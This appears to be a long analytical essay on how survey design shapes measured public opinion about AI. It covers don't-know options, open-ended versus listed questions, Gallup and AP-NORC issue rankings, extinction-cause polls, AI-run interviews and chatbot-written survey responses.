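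Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, also reject the idea that people give opinions on invented issues by a "mental coin flip". In their British study, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, and those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. Interest had a stronger effect when people were asked about it first, perhaps because those who had just called themselves interested felt they ought to have a view.

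Inferences from a name can push a poll result a long way in one direction, while random guesses cannot. Most people would probably infer that a bill called an "AI safety act" makes AI safer. Large support for such a bill could therefore come from people who have never heard of it. Their support would show that they want safer AI, but not that they support what the bill requires.

Slate Star Codex's *Bush Did North Dakota* (2020) defends the 33% of respondents in one poll who agreed that the government was covering up something about a crash that the pollsters had invented. The poll offered only degrees of agreement and disagreement, and respondents could reasonably assume that it would not ask about a made-up event. Disagreeing would have meant trusting the government on something they knew nothing about. Answers to such a question measure general trust in government rather than beliefs about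 the event. A question about whether a little-known AI company is hiding risks, with no "don't know" option, would have the same problem.

### Does the option reveal ignorance or invite laziness?

Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that pollsters should not offer a "don't know" option. Working out an opinion takes effort, and the option lets people with real views avoid that effort, which Krosnick calls satisficing. If the option mainly removed people who were guessing, the remaining answers should be better. In face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990, they found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Many survey organisations now follow their advice.

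Some people who say "don't know" have a view. In a national survey on wind energy that Smith cites, interviewers classed 45% of don't-know answers as ambivalence, meaning the person saw both sides and could not choose. On 15 policy questions in a 1956 election survey, about 34% of the answers that took no side reflected ambivalence, and about 60% reflected no opinion. Ambivalence may be common on AI, since at least 15% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll said they were both excited and concerned. A single "not sure" option combines ambivalent people with those who have never thought about the subject.

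The opposing argument is that leaving out "don't know" leads people to report opinions they don't have. Later in their experiment, Elkjær and Wlezien asked people three of the questions again, removing "don't know" for those who had been offered it before. One respondent complained that their second answer about the estate tax was "forced and therefore invalid". When "don't know" was available on that question, 38.5% chose it, more than supported either side.

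People can have an opinion on an issue while knowing few facts about it. Smith gives the example of a person who opposes any minimum wage on principle and so can reject an increase without knowing the current rate. Similarly, someone could oppose autonomous weapons without knowing which armies have them. But a person needs some idea of what a bill's safety tests are to have an opinion on whether they are strict enough.

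Elkjær and Wlezien's results support each side on different questions. Krosnick's account implies that a don't-know option should leave the ratio of support to opposition unchanged. Averaged across the eight questions, the option moved that ratio by only about 1 point, which could be chance. But on some questions it shifted the answers of the least informed respondents, who got at most one of five factual questions right. They were almost evenly divided on the estate tax without the option, but only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax when it was offered. Their answers also moved by 7 points on abortion and nearly 6 on an infrastructure bill, while those of the best informed hardly changed. On three other questions, the less informed did not shift in this way.

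People who had a "don't know" option were also more confident in the answers they gave, especially on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence that people use "don't know" when they are genuinely unsure. It is weaker evidence than the shifts in opinion, because someone who avoids thinking about a question may also be less sure of the answer.

A don't-know option therefore probably matters little when a pollster asks whether AI worries people, since most can answer from how they feel. A question about licensing large models or overriding state AI laws is more like one about the estate tax, and a poll that asks it without a don't-know option should at least ask people how sure they are.

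### What the undecided could do to a result

Suppose that 45% of people support an AI policy, 25% oppose it and 30% don't know. Support is 45% of everyone, or 45/70 = 64% of those with a view. If the undecided had to choose and a share *q* of them picked support, the result would be

45% + *q* × 30%.

Support could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If the undecided guessed at random, half would choose the policy and support would be 60%. The policy would have majority support if more than a sixth of them chose it. Reporting the 64% as the public's view means assuming that the undecided would divide exactly like everyone else.

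A split-ballot experiment can estimate *q*. In Elkjær and Wlezien's study, 14.9% of respondents gave no opinion when offered that option, and removing it raised average support by 8.5 points. Dividing 8.5 by 14.9 gives a *q* of about 57%, compared with 69% support among people who chose to give a view. The undecided seem to have been more evenly divided than everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance.

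Berinsky argued that on sensitive subjects, people who say they don't know can differ systematically from those who give an opinion. On school integration, some opponents may have said they had no opinion because they feared seeming racist. To test this, he jointly modelled whether people gave an opinion and which side they took. Both depend partly on things the survey measured, such as age and education, and partly on things it didn't. If the unmeasured influences on the two are unrelated, dropping the don't-knows causes no bias after adjusting for the measured ones. Berinsky found that the unmeasured influences were positively correlated, with an estimate almost three times its standard error. People who were more willing to answer were also more likely to favour integration, so the poll overstated support.

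Statistical corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about people who gave no answer, so an outside check is valuable. Berinsky applied the same method to polls before the 1989 New York mayoral election, in which race was a major issue, and predicted the result more accurately than the unadjusted polls had. With AI, it is less clear which opinions people would be embarrassed to admit. Workers might hide their enthusiasm for AI if their employer discourages its use, and people in the technology industry might hide their fears about it.

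### Don't-know rates in polls about AI

The share of people without an answer varies widely between AI polls. In the table, "left over" is 100% minus the total of the published answers, so it may include refusals and rounding.

| Poll | Question | No opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 2% left over |
| AP-NORC, as told by Labow, September 2026 | Pace of AI development | About 3% left over |
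| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 5% left over |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Military use of AI for surveillance | 11% left over |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Military use of AI to select targets | 13% left over |
| Pew, February 2026 | Pace of AI development | 16% "not sure" |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Benefits of AI for society against its drawbacks | 19% "don't know" |

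The Quinnipiac figures are the easiest to compare because they come from one pollster. Nearly everyone said whether a threat to human survival concerned them, but about one in eight took no position on using AI to select targets. Human survival is hardly a more familiar subject than jobs or chatbots, so the low don't-know rate on that question probably reflects the kind of question it was, since people can say how they feel without knowing how likely the danger is.

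Pew's "too quickly" figure on the pace of AI would have been a majority, between 63% and 79%, however the undecided had chosen. YouGov's result is less secure, because 36% thought the drawbacks greater, 25% thought the benefits greater, and 19% didn't know. If those who didn't know had each picked one of those two answers, more than 15 of every 19 would have had to choose the benefits to put them ahead. The drawbacks would probably have stayed ahead, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

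More people take no side on questions about whether AI systems can have feelings. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 and offered "I don't know" alongside a five-point scale of agreement. They found that 41% agreed that developers should never build AI that has experiences such as pleasure and pain, 31% disagreed, and 28% were neutral or didn't know. But 85% agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, so unfamiliarity with a subject doesn't stop people from endorsing caution about it.

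The same survey shows how leaving out a different answer can force an opinion. Some respondents had to name the year by which such AI would have a 50% chance of existing and could not answer "never". Their median answer was 2050. Yet when the researchers asked the public directly how likely it was that such AI would never exist, the median answer was 25%. The researchers warn that leaving out "never" may have made the forecasts too early, although they found no significant difference from the forecasts of people who gave probabilities for fixed dates.

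Different don't-know rates can also create false gaps between groups. In the British poll about the Public Affairs Act, men were twice as likely as women to give an opinion. Suppose that men and women with a view on an AI policy both support it by 60% to 40%, but 10% of men and 30% of women say they don't know. Support would then be 54% among all men and 42% among all women, a 12-point gap due entirely to the don't-know answers. Elkjær and Wlezien found that the effect of a don't-know option also varied with education and income, though less than with political knowledge.

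Don't-know answers affect how to read the gaps in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. If every Democrat had a view, and Republicans with a view were just as worried, 45% of Republicans would have to be unsure to bring their figure down to 29%. That is implausible, so most of the gap between the parties must be a real difference of opinion. On the same assumptions, 15% of independents being unsure would explain their gap with Democrats, and that is close to the rates in other AI polls.

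## What people name when no list is given

In the polls compared so far, the pollster brought up AI. Respondents to an open-ended question about the country's problems have to think of some problems themselves and then decide which matters most. Some never think of AI, and others think of it but put something else first. With a closed list, respondents only have to decide, because seeing or hearing an option brings it to mind.

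### What a list adds

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, Schuman and Scott (1987) used a split-ballot experiment to test how much a list changes people's answers. They asked one group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers read the other group four problems that people seldom mention (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and invited them to name a different one. Despite this invitation, 60% of the second group chose one of the four, compared with about 2% of the first group.

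In another experiment, they asked people about the most important events or changes of the previous half-century. Around 1% named the invention of the computer without a list, and around 30% chose it from one. The list arguably produced the better answer here. People without a list seem to have thought of wars and assassinations, and many would probably have agreed that the computer mattered more if someone had mentioned it.

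A list can make a minor problem look like a leading one, but an open question can miss things that people consider important but don't associate with the question's wording. Open questions may miss AI as they missed the computer, because people asked about the country's problems are likely to think of prices and politicians before a technology.

### Gallup's monthly question

Gallup's interviewers ask by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can give more than one answer, and in July 2026 the percentages totaled 133%. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than 0.5% of people named it in every month from January to July except April, when 1% did. Gallup's trend table shows 1% again in August and September. In March, when fewer than 0.5% named technology to Gallup, Quinnipiac University found that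 80% of adults were concerned about AI.

These percentages represent very few people. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so 1% would be 12 of them, and its detailed results suggest that about three named technology. The standard error of such a small count is roughly the square root of the count, so the 95% margin of error for 12 people is 1.96 × √12, or about 7 people. Gallup's weighting roughly doubles the variance, widening the margin to about 10. A published 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 0.2% to 1.8% of the population.

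That range shows that hardly anyone names technology, but it is too wide to show a trend. In Gallup's July results, an answer given by about six people rounded down to less than 1%, while one given by about seven rounded up to 1%. If about four more people had named technology, July's figure would have matched August's 1%. Combining several months would give a more reliable estimate and help show who names technology, since only 205 of July's respondents were under 35.

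Gallup may have counted some worries about AI in other categories, such as "AI taking jobs" under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment in September, so adding all of them would bring the figure for AI to 2%.

Most issues normally get a low share on this question. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. Only 3% named health care, and 1% each named crime and abortion. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* (Shin, 2025) found even lower shares in surveys that asked 10,492 Americans for the "single most important problem" between October 2023 and May 2025. Inflation, the most common answer, never got more than 7.5%, and health care got about 1%. Shin grouped only answers that used the same words, so "immigration" and "illegal immigration" were separate entries,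 whereas Gallup groups similar answers.

### Lasting concerns or this month's news

From an experiment reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), the political scientist John Geer concluded that answers to open-ended questions mostly reflect people's important concerns, not superficial ones such as whatever was recently in the headlines. His earlier paper, *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988), addressed the doubt that these questions mainly measure how articulate people are. It found that nearly everyone answers them, and that the few who don't answer seem uninterested in the question rather than unable to express themselves.

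Gallup's 2026 results suggest that the news still strongly affects which concerns people name. The share naming immigration doubled from 10% in January to 20% in February and was back to 11% by April. Mentions of police brutality fell from 2% in January to none in March. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February to 8% in April, fell to 3% in July and were at 7% in September. Geer's conclusion can still hold, because people may care about immigration all year and name it only when something reminds them. But a sudden rise in mentions is poor evidence that people have started to care more.

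The same caution would apply if an accident involving AI raised the share of people naming technology in Gallup's poll to 5%. The increase would show that people had noticed the accident, but only results from later months could show whether it had changed their priorities.

Politicians also keep issues on people's minds by arguing about them. Zaller argues that people draw many of their considerations from political messages. On AI, those messages may not yet follow clear party lines. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. This may be one reason so few people mention AI when asked about the country's problems, though Pew's result can't prove it.

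### Room for five answers

If AI is a common second or third concern, a question that accepts more than one answer should reveal it. AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to name up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Only 3%, or 27 people, gave an answer in the category "Technology/social media/AI". Some of them may have meant social media, so the share naming AI could be lower. This is the latest published wave of a question AP-NORC asks every December.

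Other issues gained far more from the extra room for answers. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), an issue brief on the same survey, reports that 41% listed a health care problem, while only 5% named health care to Gallup a month later. The environment is an even better comparison because it starts from the same level as technology. No more than 1% named it to Gallup in any month from January to September 2026, but 12% listed it for AP-NORC.

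In October 2026, AP-NORC also asked 1,119 adults about specific issues in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. The five reported shares add up to 337%, so people could clearly choose or rate several issues.

| Issue | Gallup, January 2026: most important problem | AP-NORC, December 2025: up to five problems | AP-NORC, as told by EconoTimes, October 2026: important to vote |
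|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 28% | 71% | 85% |
| Health care | 5% | 41% | 69% |
| Immigration | 10% | 44% | Not given |
| Environment | Below 0.5% | 12% | Not given |
| Technology or AI | Below 0.5% | 3% | 35% |

In the last two columns, the economy's share is a fifth higher when people are prompted and health care's is two-thirds higher, but AI's is about 12 times as high. The polls differ in what they measure, since an issue can matter to someone's vote without being a problem they want the government to work on. They were also taken ten months apart, and concern about AI may have grown in that time. But Gallup's technology figure only rose from below 0.5% to 1% between January and September, so growing concern is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Many people who say AI matters to their vote probably don't think of it until a pollster mentions it.

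Even when people are reminded of AI, it comes well behind the other issues. Thirty-five percent counted it as important to their vote, about half the share who said so about health care, while 64% chose the war with Iran. A far larger share, 91%, told Quinnipiac in September that guardrails on AI were important, according to EconoTimes, but people can agree with that without weighing AI against other issues.

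### Naming the causes of human extinction

Questions about human extinction exclude most everyday problems, such as food prices, that would otherwise compete with AI for mentions. Before mid-2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for awareness of extinction risks, asked people in the United States and the Netherlands to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, about 7% of the American and 11% of the Dutch respondents included AI.

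Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, but Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It recruited a larger sample of 1,452 adults through Prolific and weighted their answers to match the population. Respondents listed the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would include AI. Much of the public debate about AI has taken place since then, so a new survey could give a different result.

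In 2023, YouGov asked the British public to choose up to three causes from a list, and 17% chose robots or AI. Comparing that figure with the open-ended result understates how much the list helped AI. Rethink Priorities notes that YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each, whereas nearly everyone who answered the open question gave three. The open question should therefore have produced higher percentages for every cause, roughly 3/2 times YouGov's.

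| Cause | YouGov, 2023: chosen from a list | Expected with three choices each | Rethink Priorities, 2024: named without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (open version: any war or weapons of mass destruction) | 55% | 83% | 75% |
| Climate change | 38% | 57% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 44% | 37% |
| Asteroids (open version: all cosmic events) | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 26% | 9% |

The other four causes each come within about a sixth of their expected figures, but AI reaches only a third of its own. The adjustment is crude, because the categories don't match exactly and people's third choices may differ from their first two. Still, how often people name AI depends much more on being shown a list than how often they name asteroids does, although few people can have had a recent reason to think about asteroids.

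Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it listed, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of sounding silly. A list removes that fear by showing that AI is an acceptable answer. The distinction matters because people who censor themselves are already concerned about AI. A survey could test for self-censorship by telling a random half of respondents that all answers are welcome, including ones that sound like science fiction.

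American results are similar when people choose from a list. In August 2025, 16% of adult citizens told YouGov that robots or AI were among the most likely causes of human extinction, while 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. Respondents again chose about two causes each.

Figures are higher when people don't have to choose between risks. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and in the poll that Jain reported, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. When Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Everyone who answers such a question has to give a number, including people who had never considered the possibility. People who name AI without a prompt have considered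 it, but their answers don't show how likely they think it is.

Asking the same people both kinds of question would be useful. Rethink Priorities considered adding the open question to Pulse, its large survey of public attitudes, but decided that free-text answers from so many people would take too much time and money. Comparisons between whether people name AI and how they rate it therefore rely on separate samples.

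A limit on the number of answers can also distort comparisons between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI in the British survey, although the party's manifesto did not raise concerns about it. Rethink Priorities suggests this is because these voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left them room for another answer.

YouGov's American poll has the same pattern. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 12% chose AI, while among Republicans 12% chose climate change and 18% chose AI. The six-point difference on AI is close to what chance could produce. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, however, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. That question covered all of AI's risks, not only extinction, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show why a pollster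 shouldn't use a list with limited choices to decide which party worries more about AI.

### Shallow concern or strong competition

One explanation for the gap between 80% concern about AI and 1% naming technology is that people express concern when asked and then forget about it. Another is that people care about AI but care more about prices and the government, and Gallup's question records only what comes first.

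Competition among issues can hide real concern. In January 2020, 8% of Americans told Gallup that economic conditions were poor, and 10% named an economic issue as the most important problem. By July, 33% thought conditions were poor, yet only 9% named an economic issue, presumably because the pandemic had displaced the economy as their top concern.

The same was true of health care in 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that it was one of the three leading issues, along with the economy and the Iran war, when Gallup asked voters in October how important each issue was. Only 3% had named it as the top problem in September. Far fewer people name even the economy when they can give just one answer. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. But when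 Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July for the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29% gave an economic answer.

Gallup's 1% is therefore weak evidence that concern about AI is shallow. AP-NORC's 3% is harder to explain by competition from other issues, because people could name up to five problems. Suppose that the 35% who counted AI as important to their vote each had ten important issues, and that AI was equally likely to hold any rank among them. Half of them would have AI in their top five, so about 17% of the public would list it. If everyone had stopped after two problems, 7% would still have listed it. For only 3% to list it, AI must be near the bottom of most people's lists or not come to mind at all.

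But people can hold a firm attitude that doesn't readily come to mind. A person may firmly object to AI choosing military targets and still go months without thinking about it. Gallup also asks about problems facing the country "today", so someone who believes the serious harms are ten years away has little reason to mention AI.

Some voters seem to feel strongly about at least one local effect of AI. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that the construction of data centres was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Mild unease is unlikely to lead someone to call an issue "extremely important". But some of these voters may be thinking about electricity bills or land rather than AI, and others may be eager for the centres to be built.

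In the evidence so far, AI is a low priority for most Americans compared with the economy and health care, whether or not the question mentions it, and few think of it as one of the country's main problems. It is still unclear how strongly Americans feel about AI, because a count of unprompted mentions can't measure that.

A better test would be to randomly assign people to name one, three or ten problems, then have everyone rate the importance of AI and several other issues. The same people would answer again a month later and a third time after that. If people care about AI but leave it out because other problems matter more to them, the share naming it should rise steadily with the number of problems they can name, as it does for the environment. People who leave AI out of a short list but rate it as extremely important should also give similar ratings each time. If their concern is shallow,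 those ratings should change more between interviews than their ratings of health care.

Pollsters could also ask one group to name the most important problem apart from the economy and the government, and another to name the most important problem the country will face in ten years. A large rise in mentions of AI in the first group would suggest that people had been naming those two issues ahead of it. If mentions rose only in the second group, people would probably be thinking of AI as a future problem. Little change in either group would mean that AI rarely comes to mind, even when people have to set aside the economy and the government or think about the future.

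## What respondents mean, in their own words

To learn what people mean when they give an opinion about AI, a pollster can add a probe, which is a follow-up question asking what they had in mind or why they answered as they did. Counting unprompted mentions only measures how readily people think of AI.

### How probes and AI interviewers work

The simplest probe is a text box, placed after a closed-ended question, that asks all respondents to explain their answer. There are no follow-up questions, so if someone types "it's dangerous", the researcher can't tell whether they mean fake videos, unemployment or autonomous weapons.

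A human interviewer could ask respondents what they mean, but interviewing thousands of people this way costs too much for most surveys. An AI interviewer is a language model that asks open questions and follows up on the replies. After the respondent answers the closed question, the model asks for the reasoning behind the answer. If the respondent says "it's dangerous", the model might ask for an example, and then whether the respondent has seen this happen. Researchers control the conversation through written instructions, which typically list the topics to cover and tell the model not to suggest answers. Haaland and colleagues expect such follow-ups to produce deeper answers than a text box does.

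Follow-up questions can also change which category an answer belongs in. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used a version of its Claude chatbot to interview Claude users in December 2025. Many began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. A text box would have recorded only the wish to get more work done. But asking people why they want something practical may lead them to offer a more admirable wish.

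### Thinking of oneself or of society

Second Raven, which publishes its polling analyses on Substack, ran the October 2025 survey that repeated the Ipsos statement about AI's benefits and drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked the 500 respondents, who were matched to the census, what they had been picturing when they answered. According to *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical software. Second Raven also sorted people by whether they had considered AI's effects on society, such as job losses and surveillance, or only its effects on individuals.

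| What respondents considered | Share of sample | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The article's phrase "nearly opposite answers" is an exaggeration, because the first group was strongly positive and the second was split. In the second group, of about 180 people, disagreement led by 8 points with a margin of error of about 12, so that lead could be chance. The share of people who saw more benefits differed between the groups by 31 points, with a margin of about 9, so that difference is very unlikely to be chance.

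In the whole sample, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, whereas Ipsos had found 42% and 41%. Different answer options could explain part of this gap. The article doesn't list its options, but 30% of its respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with about 17% for Ipsos. If Second Raven offered a neutral answer and Ipsos didn't, that could account for up to 13 points of the 21-point difference in disagreement. It can't explain why agreement was 8 points higher, since an extra option only draws people away from the others. Agreement may have been higher because people who dislike AI were less willing to talk to an AI interviewer.

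Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended "entirely" on what they were thinking about. Its design can't show that, because the interview came after the closed question. Someone who has just said that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits needs a reason, and job losses are an obvious one. People who rarely use AI may also have fewer personal benefits to describe and be more pessimistic about it anyway. The longer someone talks, the more likely they are to mention society.

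Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked the same 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society and on themselves. In February, 16% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be positive and 40% expected it to be negative. For the impact on "you, personally", the shares were 23% and 31%. The balance of opinion (positive minus negative) was 16 points lower for society than for the respondent, whereas it differed by 60 points between Second Raven's two groups. Pew's questions were about the future, and some people may have kept their second answer close to their first. But the comparison suggests that thinking about society does make people more negative, and that most of Second Raven's gap comes from differences between the people who bring up society and those who don't. Asking random halves of a sample about society and about their own lives would give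 a cleaner estimate.

Pew Research Center also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI in general (6%). Fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars. Pew no longer defined AI before asking, so its old definition couldn't influence these answers. Generative AI of all kinds made up only about 42% of the answers, whereas most of Second Raven's respondents had it in mind. The Ipsos statement refers to "products and services", which probably made people think of tools they use.

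### Why people rejected a statement on extinction

In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

The 26% may have disagreed because they thought AI couldn't cause extinction, or for other reasons. To learn why people disagree, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* put the statement to 1,101 other American adults from Prolific and asked them to briefly explain their answers. The researchers then coded the replies of the 342 who disagreed, assigning each to one or more categories.

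| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many people in the largest group objected to the statement's comparison of AI to nuclear war and pandemics, which they said were more serious. Some of them may still have wanted action on AI. About 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, explicitly wrote that AI would not cause extinction, and others may have believed this without writing it. Some of those 80 also worried about other dangers, such as governments using AI against their own citizens.

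Younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people (43.3% vs. 27.8%), perhaps because many of these replies were about climate change. Rethink Priorities found this by searching for differences between groups, so it recommends confirming the result in a larger sample.

These percentages describe opinion in 2023, and some of the objections are less convincing now. One person was reassured because Apple's Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. Fewer people today would probably say that AI isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The objection to ranking AI alongside nuclear war doesn't depend on how capable AI was in 2023, so it may have held up better.

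### Conversations at scale

Newer studies have let people raise extinction themselves. Between 15 and 30 April 2026, YouGov held 1,184 conversations with American panel members who had agreed to talk to an AI interviewer. The interviewer first asked what the person would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and the conversation continued for at most 12 questions. One in five people raised long-term existential risk, and they came back to it nearly six times each on average. More people talked about everyday uses (63%), corporate responsibility (32%) and jobs (29%), while 19% discussed governance and regulation.

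The opening prompt probably helped put everyday uses first, because it suggested that people might talk about their experiences with AI and what they wanted it to do for them. People addressing company leaders also have more reason to bring up corporate behaviour than what Congress should do. The 19% is therefore compatible with polls in which large majorities want more regulation. The participants had volunteered, and YouGov says they don't represent the country.

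Anthropic's study was far larger, with 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviewer first asked people what they would want AI to do if they had a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk was raised by 6.7%, a third of YouGov's figure, but YouGov's category was broader and included AI as a weapon and large-scale harm to society. Anthropic warns that its interviewees already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that asking about their hopes first may have made them more positive. Some people may also have been polite because they were discussing AI with the company's own product.

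In a conventional survey from the same months, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov show 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% were worried about job loss. In the interviews, about 25% of North American users raised jobs or the economy. Claude users are not typical Americans, but 54% of the survey respondents who used AI at work every day were still worried about job loss. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from showing people a list and from counting those who were only "somewhat worried".

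### What AI researchers worry about

Experts also answer differently when they use their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 authors of recent papers on AI and related subjects, asked them "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and analysed 4,260 responses. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was named in 3.4% of responses, which the paper presents as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and policy.

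That conclusion goes further than the question allows. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe might still name misuse as the biggest worry. No category got more than 11%, and the paper has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Some answers fell into more than one category, so the combined share for all four is between 4.0% and 10.4%. At the upper end, these worries would be about as common as malicious use.

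When the same researchers chose from a list of harms, the use of data without consent was among their top three. When they answered in their own words, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. Even people who work on AI seem to need a reminder of some concerns, although the list let them choose several harms and the open question asked for only one. The survey ended in July 2024 and had a response rate of 7.6%, so it is a poor guide to what researchers as a whole worry about now.

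### Reasons given afterwards

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a critique of asking people to explain themselves. Haaland and colleagues summarise the objection as a concern that people often justify a decision afterwards instead of reporting how they made it. They also cite a growing body of research finding that people can often describe the main elements of their decisions accurately. Even an invented reason shows how someone makes sense of their opinion.

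Stated reasons are probably least reliable when people had no settled opinion to explain. Someone who chose "disagree" almost at random will usually still write something if the next screen asks why. Rethink Priorities warns that answering people's stated objections might not change their minds, because those objections may not be what led them to disagree. An experiment could test this for the largest group, who objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. If the comparison really led them to disagree, removing it for a random half of the sample should reduce disagreement. If disagreement stayed the same, the comparison was probably just a convenient reason to give.

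### Steering and silence

Open questions can steer people just as closed ones can. From 23 March to 3 April 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* recorded 1,087 American adults answering open questions aloud. Most leaned against AI in warfare when the question was general, but a plurality supported it after hearing about a specific case, in which the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them within a day. A narrow majority in Quinnipiac's March poll had opposed using AI to select targets. Slingshot's respondents distinguished between AI that analyses data and AI that makes the decision, which could explain the difference, but they had also heard about a military success before giving their opinion.

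AI interviewers can steer people less visibly, because each person gets different follow-up questions. If only some people get the question "What about jobs?", the share who mention jobs depends partly on which follow-ups the model generates. Publishing the transcripts, or at least the model's instructions, would let other researchers check for this.

Some people skip open-ended questions. In the survey of AI researchers, 13% left the box about their biggest worry blank. When Pew asked for just a few words about the first type of AI that came to mind, 8% gave no answer. If those who skip are mostly uninterested, as John Geer's research on open questions suggested, the remaining answers will make the public seem more engaged with AI than it is.

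Among those who do answer, fluent writers have more influence on the results. A person who writes four sentences can count toward several themes, while one who writes "don't trust it" counts toward one at most. Recording speech, as Slingshot did, may help people who find typing difficult, but talkative people will still say more. Haaland and colleagues point out that recordings also preserve emotion in the voice.

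### Answers written by chatbots

Paid survey respondents can paste an open-ended question into a chatbot and submit its answer. Estimates of how often this happens range from almost never to most of the time, partly because they measure different things.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants on an online research platform said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. That share includes people who had done so only once. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) looked at individual answers instead of people, and classified about 31% of answers in studies after 2022 as machine-written. Its detection method also flagged some answers from before chatbots were widely available, so some of the 31% are probably false alarms.

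The best evidence on how often respondents use AI comes from observing what they did. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific. Of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, and the rate did not rise over time. Although 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. In a separate sample of Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study when asked directly. About 63% of that sample used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the sample had used ChatGPT on a study, so self-reports seem to miss most people who have used AI this way.

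The 1% figure probably understates the rate for studies with open questions, because it covers submissions of every kind. About 57% of the cases, or 0.6% of all submissions, involved free-form answers. If one study in ten had asked for written answers, about 6% of submissions to those studies would have been affected. The researchers also saw only ChatGPT histories, although three-quarters of the workers regularly used another AI service.

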